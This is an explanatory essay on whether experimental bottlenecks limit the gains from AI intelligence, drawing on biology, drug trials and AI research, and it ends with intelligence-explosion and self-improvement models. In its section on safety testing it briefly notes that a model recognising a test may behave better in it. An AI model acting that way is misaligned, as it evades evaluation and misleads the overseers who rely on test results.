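Nobody can learn in a month how a new kind of company does over ten years, however clever they are. The objection's second conclusion, generalised from cases like this, is that more intelligence alone brings limited gains where knowledge has to come from slow observation. An *experimental bottleneck* is a limit on progress set by how fast people can gather observations from the world, rather than how fast they can think about them. Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that such bottlenecks exist, but they disagree about how much a better thinker can do with few observations and how much it can speed up the observing.

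### What faster thinking can do by itself

The returns to intelligence in a field are what better or faster thinking adds on its own. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes the idea from economics in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. Amodei asks what would similarly limit progress in a world with plenty of intelligence.

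Suppose a research project takes ten years, of which seven go on running experiments and three on planning, analysis and writing. If $e$ is the share of time spent on experiments, $x$ is how many times faster the experimental part becomes, and $y$ is how many times faster the thinking becomes, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{e}{x} + \dfrac{1-e}{y}}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

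| Experiments | Thinking | Length of the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Ten times faster | 7.3 years | 1.37 |
| Unchanged | Instant | 7 years | 1.43 |
| Cut to a fifth | Unchanged | 4.4 years | 2.3 |
| Cut to a fifth | Instant | 1.4 years | 7.1 |

Infinitely fast thinking shortens the project by only three years, and most of that gain comes from the first tenfold speedup. The project becomes much shorter if better thinking also cuts the experimental work to a fifth, for example by skipping tests with predictable results or getting a design right the first time. The gain from better thinking therefore depends mainly on how much experimental work it can replace.

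The formula describes a single project. A field can run many projects at once, and more thinkers could start more of them, but only while laboratories are free to do the work. Once the laboratories are full, the field can speed up only by learning more from each experiment or building more laboratories.

### Amodei's limits and his forecast for biology

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can order materials and direct laboratory work. He rejects both the idea that this would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. His guess at what would hold such a system back has five parts:

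1. **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
2. **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
3. **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so small errors in a prediction grow until the prediction is useless.
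4. **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reasons. Amodei's examples of technologies held back include nuclear power and elevators.
5. **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computing takes a minimum amount of energy.

The third limit is that small errors in measuring the starting conditions can grow quickly. If errors double every day, measuring those conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only ten days.

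Amodei expects several of these limits to loosen with time. Without particle accelerator data, an intelligent system can't choose between physics theories this year, but it could help build a bigger accelerator. It could also invent a test on cells in a dish to replace a slow animal test. The returns to intelligence may therefore be low over one year but high over twenty.

Amodei forecasts that powerful AI would give biology the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. By the formula above, if experiments take 70% of the time, a tenfold speed-up requires cutting the time they take to a seventh, even if thinking is instant. He doubts that biologists could make 100 years of progress in a single year, because too many experiments and pieces of equipment would have to work the first time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That would be a similar speed-up, but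 the same delay would take up a smaller share of the longer period.

The forecast relies on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives over half of all progress in biology. It also relies on his view that better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often, which he holds for three reasons. The discoveries come from a few people, often the same ones repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters. Many could have been made years earlier. And successful projects often began as poorly funded side projects, so a lack of money doesn't seem to have been the obstacle.

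These are reasonable clues, but each has another explanation. Scientists who make one discovery attract better students and equipment, which helps them make the next. The early history of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool that is Amodei's main example of a late discovery, also gives mixed evidence. Japanese researchers noticed the repeated DNA in bacteria in 1987. In 2005 several groups, including Francisco Mojica's in Spain, reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and suggested that bacteria used them for defence. They found this by comparing sequences in databases, so a sharper researcher might have found it sooner, but probably not in 1987, when biologists had sequenced very little bacterial or viral DNA. Experiments on yogurt bacteria confirmed the idea in 2007. Researchers then needed several more years of laboratory work to identify the parts that made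 a programmable cutting tool in 2012. Better thinking could have removed some of those 25 years, but probably not most of them.

### The fewest experiments that can settle a question

In a simple case, information theory gives an exact limit on how far thought can replace experiment. Suppose 1,024 explanations of an effect are equally likely, exactly one is right, and every experiment has a yes-or-no result. Testing the explanations one by one takes about 512 experiments on average. A researcher who can design each experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations needs only 10, which is the limit, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

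Choosing experiments well therefore cuts the work about fiftyfold, which is more than enough for Amodei's forecast. But no intelligence can do better than 10 on average without prior information. If $p_i$ is the probability of explanation $i$ before the first experiment, the average number of yes-or-no experiments needed to be certain is at least

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

$H$ equals 10 when all 1,024 explanations are equally likely. If earlier research has made one explanation 50% likely and the others share the rest equally, $H$ falls to about 6. If each experiment has a random 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, settling the original question with high confidence takes about 19 experiments instead of 10.

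Better instruments can get below the limit because their results can have more than two possible values. An experiment with 1,024 possible readings, one for each explanation, could identify the correct explanation in a single run. This is a good reason to expect a lot from the measuring tools Amodei emphasises. A DNA sequencer returns billions of letters per run, although most of them are irrelevant to any particular question.

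The ten experiments can also all run on the same day if a researcher numbers the explanations in binary and has each experiment test one digit of the right answer's number. This works only if suitable experiments exist. A chemist looking for one active compound among 1,024 can pool 512 of them in a tube, provided they don't interfere with each other. Drug testing is much closer to trying candidates one by one, because a doctor can't give a patient 512 drugs to find out whether one of them works.

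### Yudkowsky on how little people learn from what they see

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the limit is real but that people are so far from it that it hardly matters. His essay on AlphaGo Zero for MIRI sets out what someone would have to believe about "empirical bits", the facts one can learn only from the world, to be confident that AI will not improve suddenly. They would have to believe that these facts are hard to learn even for an AI that gets through centuries of human learning in three days, that people collected them over centuries, and that AI cannot absorb them quickly from people, even though people absorb them from each other. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption" because the world would end if people relied on it and it were false.

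The last of those beliefs now looks wrong, because language models absorb a large part of the written record in a few months of training. The claim about facts that nobody has collected yet still stands, and AlphaGo Zero is poor evidence on it. Yudkowsky points out that people took centuries to learn Go although the rules gave them all the facts they needed. But AlphaGo Zero had millions of practice games, so it showed what a system can do with nearly unlimited experience, not whether it can learn more from each observation.

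Yudkowsky's best-known argument for that claim is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at the Earth. They send 4,194,304 bits, roughly half a megabyte, over about a month and a half. People work out that the signal is a picture, and some suspect that it shows objects in five-dimensional space. A second picture confirms this ten years later. The third lets physicists correct their equations for how the objects move, and later pictures match their predictions almost exactly. The senders turn out to be slow-witted aliens who live in another universe and are simulating ours. Humanity learns their psychology, gets onto their internet and builds its own machines in their world, all within three days from the aliens' point of view.

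Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very inefficient use of what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as the dominant hypothesis. He concedes that, even in theory, one more bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit unrelated to a question can't help answer it.

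The example of the apple shows how much those concessions matter. At the Earth's surface, Einstein's theory differs from Newton's by about one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is roughly a nanometre, while a webcam pixel might cover a millimetre, so those three frames can't show which theory is right. A superintelligence could think of general relativity and might prefer it for its elegance, but would need other observations to confirm it.

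In this case, though, the observations existed. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein's theory explained the difference in 1915, so physicists had held an important clue for 56 years without being able to use it. Don Swanson's work on fish oil also drew on neglected evidence. Existing records therefore likely contain many more discoveries, and a system that has read all those records has an obvious advantage in finding them. But Le Verrier's clue came from astronomers who had been timing Mercury's passages across the Sun since the 1690s. These cases support Yudkowsky's claim that people waste data, but there is much weaker support for reading his story to mean that a little data about anything is enough.

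The story also leaves out how much computing power thinking takes. Its theoretical limit applies to a reasoner that checks every computable explanation, which would take an infinite amount. In the story, humanity makes up for this by thinking for half a billion years.

### Calculating instead of observing

If the laws of physics are known, a sufficiently clever system might calculate the result of an experiment and not bother to run it. Physicists have had the equation that governs ordinary chemistry, Schrödinger's equation, since 1926. Solving it exactly is another matter, because every electron affects every other. To describe $N$ electrons on a grid with $K$ points in each of three directions, a computer must store about

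$$K^{3N}$$

numbers. One unit of table salt, a sodium atom and a chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Even a crude grid with ten points in each direction requires $10^{84}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore approximate. A popular method, density functional theory, replaces the separate electrons with their overall density. In its simplest form, the work grows with about the cube of the number of electrons, so ten times as many electrons take 1,000 times as long. This version often gets the *band gap* wrong by a factor of two. The band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and it determines, among other things, the colour of an LED. The work for a more accurate method, GW, grows with roughly the fourth power, so a calculation that takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons takes nearly two years for 1,000 and 19,000 years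 for 10,000. In tests that Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues published in 2006, even a refined version of GW got the band gap of zinc oxide, a simple crystal, wrong by around a tenth.

Brute force is infeasible at this scale, but a cleverer approximation may still be possible. A problem that is intractable in general can be easy in the cases people care about. Computers can also produce their own training data. In 2025 Meta and its partners released over 100 million density functional calculations on molecules, which had taken about six billion processor-hours. Neural networks trained on the collection estimate the same quantities far faster. Here computation replaces observation, but the networks inherit the errors of the method that produced their data, so someone still has to check important results in a laboratory.

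Calculation also can't supply facts about a particular object. Physicists can calculate the band gap of pure silicon, but the band gap of a given lump of silicon depends on its impurities, which somebody has to measure. An invasion planner who doesn't know the enemy's morale has the same difficulty.

### What AlphaFold's data cost

Working out a protein's shape from physics alone seemed hopeless for most proteins, and people often cite AlphaFold as evidence that such problems won't stay hopeless. In a blind test in 2020, it predicted structures that experimenters had found but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, where 90 roughly matches the accuracy of an experiment. But AlphaFold avoided the physics calculation by learning from observations, so it is weaker evidence that intelligence can succeed without observations.

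DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven. The archive's American operators put the average cost of replacing a structure at around $100,000, so replacing them all would cost about $17 billion. The final training run took about 11 days. AlphaFold also compares each protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species, because parts of a protein that change together over evolution often touch. Those sequences came from decades of DNA sequencing.

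AlphaFold relied on the results of 50 years of experiments, which supports the objection. DeepMind and its partners have since used it to publish over 200 million predicted structures, more than 1,000 for every one that experimenters had supplied. Not all of the predictions are reliable, and many are for close relatives of known proteins, but no laboratory could have determined more than a tiny fraction of these structures.

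AlphaFold may not have needed all the data it had. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues built an open copy called OpenFold and retrained it on samples of the archive. With about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual training set, it came close to the accuracy it reached with the full set. If that holds generally, a better method could have worked decades earlier, when the archive was much smaller. This supports Amodei and Yudkowsky, but researchers developed their methods by testing them on the growing archive, and nobody in 1998 could have known that 10,000 chains would be enough.

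Few fields have an archive like this. Protein structures are all the same kind of data, journals began to require researchers to deposit them, and a structure measured in 1985 is still correct. By contrast, records of how patients respond to drugs are scattered, private and inconsistent between hospitals.

### Drug trials

Chemists can use a protein's structure to design a drug, but they can't tell from the structure whether the drug will help a patient. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, studied drugs in development between 2011 and 2020 and found that the successful ones took about ten and a half years to go from the first human trial to approval.

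| Stage | Average length | Share that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I, mainly safety | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II, first signs of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III, large trials | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulators' review | 1.3 years | 91% approved |

Multiplying the shares gives a success rate of about 8%, or one approval for every 13 drugs that enter trials. If better thinking doubled the success rate in Phase II, where most drugs fail, companies would need to test only six or seven drugs for each approval. That would be worth a great deal of money and give patients twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials, but each drug would still take more than ten years.

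Amodei argues that the trials themselves would shrink if the drugs were better, because much of the delay comes from measuring benefits that are barely there. The statistics bear him out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit, a standard trial needs roughly

$$n = \frac{16}{d^2}$$

patients in each group, where $d$ is the size of the benefit compared with the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with $d = 0.1$ needs 1,600 patients per group, while one with $d = 0.5$ needs 64. A drug five times as effective therefore needs a trial one twenty-fifth the size.

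Amodei's example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19, which he says took nine months and thinks could have taken two. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Pfizer's trial of a similar vaccine had over 40,000 participants, and its main result was based on 170 cases of the disease, 162 of them in the placebo group. Although the vaccine worked extremely well, the researchers still had to wait for enough people to catch the virus before they could show it.

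Making a drug more effective also doesn't make its rare harms easier to detect. A trial must treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. An accurate enough theory of the body might predict the side effect, but regulators would need evidence of the theory's accuracy before relying on it.

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is an early test of what AI can do in drug development. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with, and had a candidate after about 18 months, much faster than usual. In a trial of 71 patients reported in 2025, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. The result is promising, but the trial was small and short. About six years after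 the project began, the drug still needed larger trials, which AI had not made any shorter.

The most direct way to shorten a trial is to measure something that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about. Amodei predicts that the human lifespan will double in the first decade or so of powerful AI, and he wants reliable markers of ageing because without them nobody could confirm this until many decades later. He specifies that the markers must stay accurate when researchers select treatments to improve them. Irregular heartbeats did not meet this requirement as a marker of the risk of death after a heart attack. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular beats, because patients with many of them were more likely to die. When American researchers later ran a large trial of two of these drugs, 63 of 755 treated patients died, compared with 26 of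 743 on a placebo. The drugs increased deaths even though they suppressed irregular beats, and only the slow trial revealed this.

### Making observation faster

Amodei's case depends more on running better experiments sooner than on thinking without experiments. He means a "virtual biologist" that invents methods and directs laboratories, and he complains that people instead picture AI as a tool for analysing data. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have pursued his approach by simulating cells and by automating the laboratory.

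A *virtual cell* is a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or to a change in its genes. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released one called State. The institute trained it on data from nearly 170 million undisturbed cells and over 100 million cells that experimenters had altered. Automated equipment can now, in a single experiment, measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of a million cells, so the supply of data is growing quickly.

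Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders (2025) tested how well seven deep-learning models predict the effects of switching genes on or off. For pairs of genes, none of the models did better than a rule that simply adds up the effects of changing each gene alone. Researchers at the company Shift Bioscience replied that some common measures of success give nearly the same score to good and useless predictions, and that models do beat simple rules on better measures. Even on that view, virtual cells are far from replacing the experiments they imitate. AlphaFold had 50 years of exact structures to learn from, while measurements of gene activity are noisy and change with the type of cell and the time of day.

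An unreliable model can still help researchers decide what to test. In October 2025, Google and Yale University described a model that had screened over 4,000 drugs for one that would make tumours more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. It picked out silmitasertib, which nobody had reported as having this effect. In laboratory tests on human cells, combining the drug with a weak immune signal increased the signal that makes cells visible to the immune system by about half. The model saved thousands of experiments, but more are needed to find out whether the treatment works in patients.

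Automated laboratories speed up the experiments directly. Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University built a system that makes quantum dots, tiny crystals used in displays, by pumping chemicals through narrow tubes. Earlier versions had to wait up to an hour for each reaction to finish before measuring the result. The version the group described in 2025 keeps changing the mixture as it flows and takes a measurement every half second, which yields at least ten times as much data. The reactions are no faster than before, so the gain comes from reducing the equipment's idle time rather than from overcoming a limit set by nature.

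In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to a laboratory run largely by robots. The model designed experiments on making proteins outside living cells, received the results, and designed the next set. In six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing one protein by 40% compared with the previous best. Each round averaged about 6,000 experiments, so this is a problem where parallel work makes up for slow steps. The problem also had a clear score, the cost per gram of protein, and a failed mixture cost little.

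When experiments are automated, checking the results can become the limit on how fast they produce knowledge. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists examined the measurements and argued that the software had misidentified many of the products, and that none was a new material.

### Limits outside the laboratory

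The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe the slowest steps come after an invention exists. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications, and argue that each moves at its own pace. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that an AI system couldn't escape these limits by improving its own design, because the limits are outside the system.

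Some of this is a different claim from the objection's second conclusion. If a hospital takes ten years to adopt a proven treatment, doctors are slow to use knowledge they already have, and better experiments wouldn't help. But Narayanan also argues that much of the knowledge comes from use. In his slides for a World Bank conference, he cites the decades it took to develop self-driving cars and says that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing. An AI travel agent, for instance, has to encounter the strange problems of real bookings before it can learn to handle them, and customers may not want it to learn on their trips. Where mistakes are expensive, companies will let AI learn only slowly.

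In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, asks whether a system could train on games, code and simulations, where data is plentiful, and then manage messier tasks with little further practice. Narayanan agrees that significant generalisation from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would be strong evidence against his speed limit. His version of the second conclusion therefore depends on the first. If practice on game-like tasks did prepare a system for the open world, the system would need much less experience there, which is slow to gather. The evidence so far is that such practice carries over to some extent, at least between tasks that a model does in text.

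Cotra also doubts that the average speed of adoption is what matters. Hospitals and courts may take decades, but the first large effects will come from the users who face the fewest obstacles, such as criminals, who don't wait for regulators. This is a good reply to the claim that AI's effects must be gradual everywhere, but it doesn't show that the fastest users could do without an experiment that hasn't been run.

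Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. They think good forecasters already get nearly everything they can out of the available information, and that the rest is chance. If so, this is another kind of limit, because more intelligence would help little even with instant feedback. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI systems that raised more money than professional canvassers are some evidence against the prediction about persuasion, although giving to charity isn't clearly against anyone's interests. One win in a forecasting cup is too little evidence to settle the prediction about forecasting.

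These limits combine differently across fields. Amodei thinks medicine is unusual because approved treatments generally reach patients, so most of the delay comes before approval, where better drugs and better experiments could reduce it. Air traffic control, an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, is nearly the reverse, since it still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though engineers know how to build something better and everyone can see the problems this delay causes.

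## AI research as a test case

AI research is a good candidate for a real-world field that resembles Go. Its experiments consist of training and testing programs, so researchers mostly wait for computers, whereas biologists have to wait for cells to grow. AI researchers can also run many experiments at once and often score each with a single number. Whether the resemblance holds may matter more here than in any other field, because a system that speeds up AI research helps to build its own successor, which may be even better at the same work.

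### Which parts resemble Go

In small experiments, AI researchers have nearly everything a perfect simulator supplies. They can save a half-trained network, copy it ten times and continue training each copy with a different setting. Doctors and generals cannot return to a saved point and try again. A failed run wastes some electricity and harms nobody. These advantages shrink as the networks get larger, and they mostly disappear when researchers are choosing what to work on.

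| Task | Simulator | Score | Cost of a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code | The computer itself, which is exact | Running time, with tests that the output is still right | Seconds or minutes |
| Tuning a small model | Exact for that model, approximate for larger ones | Prediction error or a benchmark | Minutes or hours on a few chips |
| Training a large model | Smaller models, which can mislead | Benchmarks, which cover only part of what people want | Weeks or months on thousands of chips |
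| Choosing a research direction | None | Other researchers' opinions, then years of later work | Months of people's time |
| Judging safety | Test situations, which may differ from real use | Disputed, and blind to whatever nobody tested | Low for a test, possibly very high for a failure in use |

Researchers usually try an idea on small networks before paying for a large run, so the small networks serve as an imperfect simulator of large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for the first stage of training by a factor of 1.5 per year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. If that is right, some of the most valuable ideas look mediocre in small tests and show their value only in expensive runs.

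Research directions are hard to score even after the work is finished. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice given the same papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. A system that learned from acceptance decisions would get a very noisy reward several months late.

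Safety is hard to score, even though a researcher can put a model through thousands of test conversations in an hour. The tests can't cover situations nobody has thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. If the tests find no failures, that only limits how common failures can be, just as a drug trial can miss rare side effects.

### Progress on scored tasks

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system. The model has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

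Anthropic warns that this is not a real-world training speed-up, because the figure depends on how slow the starting code was. Code that engineers have already tuned has much less room to improve. If it already gets half of what the chip could deliver, it can be made at most twice as fast. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve made one important component of Gemini's training code 23% faster, but this shortened training as a whole by only 1%. Whitfill and Wu (2025) cite this result as an example of AI improving AI in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

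Another of Anthropic's experiments came closer to research. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

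Anthropic also tested research judgement, using 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, acted as judge. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test is decent evidence that newer models have better judgement than older ones, but poor evidence that they surpass researchers.

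If scored tasks made up most of AI research, Anthropic's overall progress should have accelerated enormously. In March 2026 the company asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. Yet in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said that internal measures did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that the model was far from substituting for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic had come to a similar view of Claude Opus 5 in July.

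METR (2026) examined the same question for Opus 5.5, with ten working days of access and five tasks, including a low-budget race to train a small language model and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own.

AI can speed up individuals' work a lot while speeding up the company's progress only modestly. If AI quadruples the speed of work that takes up 40% of a project's time, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes 1.43 times as fast. Anthropic has already noticed that code review causes delays, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can check it. The September finding also leaves room for a substantial effect, since the company's progress could be 50% faster without being twice as fast.

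### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that has no exact score. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables of data can detect that new data differ from what it was given before. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for renting chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

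The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 study collaborators who answered a question about this, 9 had predicted that the agents would hit errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rated the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

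Criticism didn't fix the projects. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents needed to start again with a better experiment, but they mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could serve as a reward for training, and progress might then be quick. Their experiment can't show whether these reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

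Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result probably isn't specific to one system. It may not hold for long, though, because models have improved quickly at the scored tasks.

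Eric Jang's 2026 project to rebuild a Go program with AI tools falls between the two kinds of work. The final score is easy to get, because the finished program can play a few hundred games against an existing one while a computer counts the wins. Decisions along the way are harder to evaluate. The network has to train for a while before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped, and a lost match doesn't show which of a dozen changes caused the loss. Jang also knew that the project could succeed, since DeepMind had published its method and KataGo's code was open. His project was therefore mostly engineering towards a known goal, which the agents in the NeurIPS experiment also did well.

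### Whether labour can replace compute

Even a system with excellent judgement needs computers to test its ideas. If AI supplied a huge amount of research labour but the number of chips stayed the same, progress would depend on how far thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$, which is the percentage by which companies increase computing per researcher when researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing. An increase of 2% means $\sigma$ is 2, and an increase of half a percent means it is 0.5.

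Whitfill and Wu combine computing for experiments, $K$, and research labour, $L$, into a total research effort $R$ with a standard formula:

$$R = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on computing. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. If the weights are equal and each input starts at one unit, adding labour without adding chips raises research effort as follows.

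| Research labour | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| 1 million times as much | 2.0 times | 1,000 times | about 250,000 times |

With $\sigma = 0.5$, even a million times as much labour can't more than double the research effort. The formula is then the same as the one for a project that spends half its time on experiments. Any value below one sets a ceiling of this kind, but the ceiling rises steeply as $\sigma$ approaches one, from 2 times at 0.5 to 16 times at 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9. A sceptic therefore needs $\sigma$ to be well below one, because a ceiling of 512 would allow a great deal of progress before it mattered.

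Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much less expensive relative to salaries in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In their first model, this gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace computing. Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of their company's largest models. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even though computing became less expensive. This model gives a $\sigma$ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

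The data can't show which model is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu's only source for research computing was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this holds the number of large experiments constant, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second model's equation, so part of the model's very close fit comes from the assumption. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive.

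They suggest that AI companies could find out directly by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. That would be expensive, though it would cost less if AI supplied the labour. A simpler option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that progress could be rapid once AI can do the research, because the feedback from better software could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, even without more chips. They accept that limited computing power could slow this progress but doubt that it would prevent it. More capable researchers can choose experiments better, learn more from small ones and stop a run once its result is clear. More efficient algorithms also allow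 more experiments on the same chips.

That last reply depends on how large experiments must be to be useful. A better algorithm lets a company train a model of today's ability with less computing, so it can run more experiments at that level. But Whitfill and Wu's second model assumes that useful experiments have to match the scale of the largest model the company can train, in which case the same chips still allow the same number of them. Small experiments have certainly been useful in the past, or researchers would not run so many. It is unclear how long they would remain useful if the number of large ones stopped growing.

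Whitfill and Wu also work out what an explosion would require. In their model, the quality of algorithms, $A$, improves at the rate

$$\dot A = \theta A^{\phi} R^{\lambda}$$

where $\theta$ is a constant, $\phi$ measures whether past progress makes further progress easier, and $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If $\sigma$ is above one, explosive growth requires $\phi + \lambda > 1$, which they consider possible. If it is below one, $\phi$ alone has to exceed 1. Progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI, which they find fairly implausible.

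Computing may not be the only scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiments aside and examines when AI labour can replace human labour. In its model, better technology yields more AI research from the same computing and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks complement each other, so extra AI labour on some can't fully make up for a shortage of people on the rest. If this model is right, the weak judgement that agents showed in the NeurIPS experiment could hold back a whole project, however fast they write code.

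### The strength of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole loop by asking whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. They call such acceleration *self-sustaining*. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

Their calculation starts from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the same result takes a third of the computing. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year. On past evidence, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to the index. For progress to speed up by itself, a seven-point gain has to more than triple research effort, because the next tripling of efficiency is harder to find. That requires roughly 15% more research effort per point.

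The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, productivity has risen by about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, it would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

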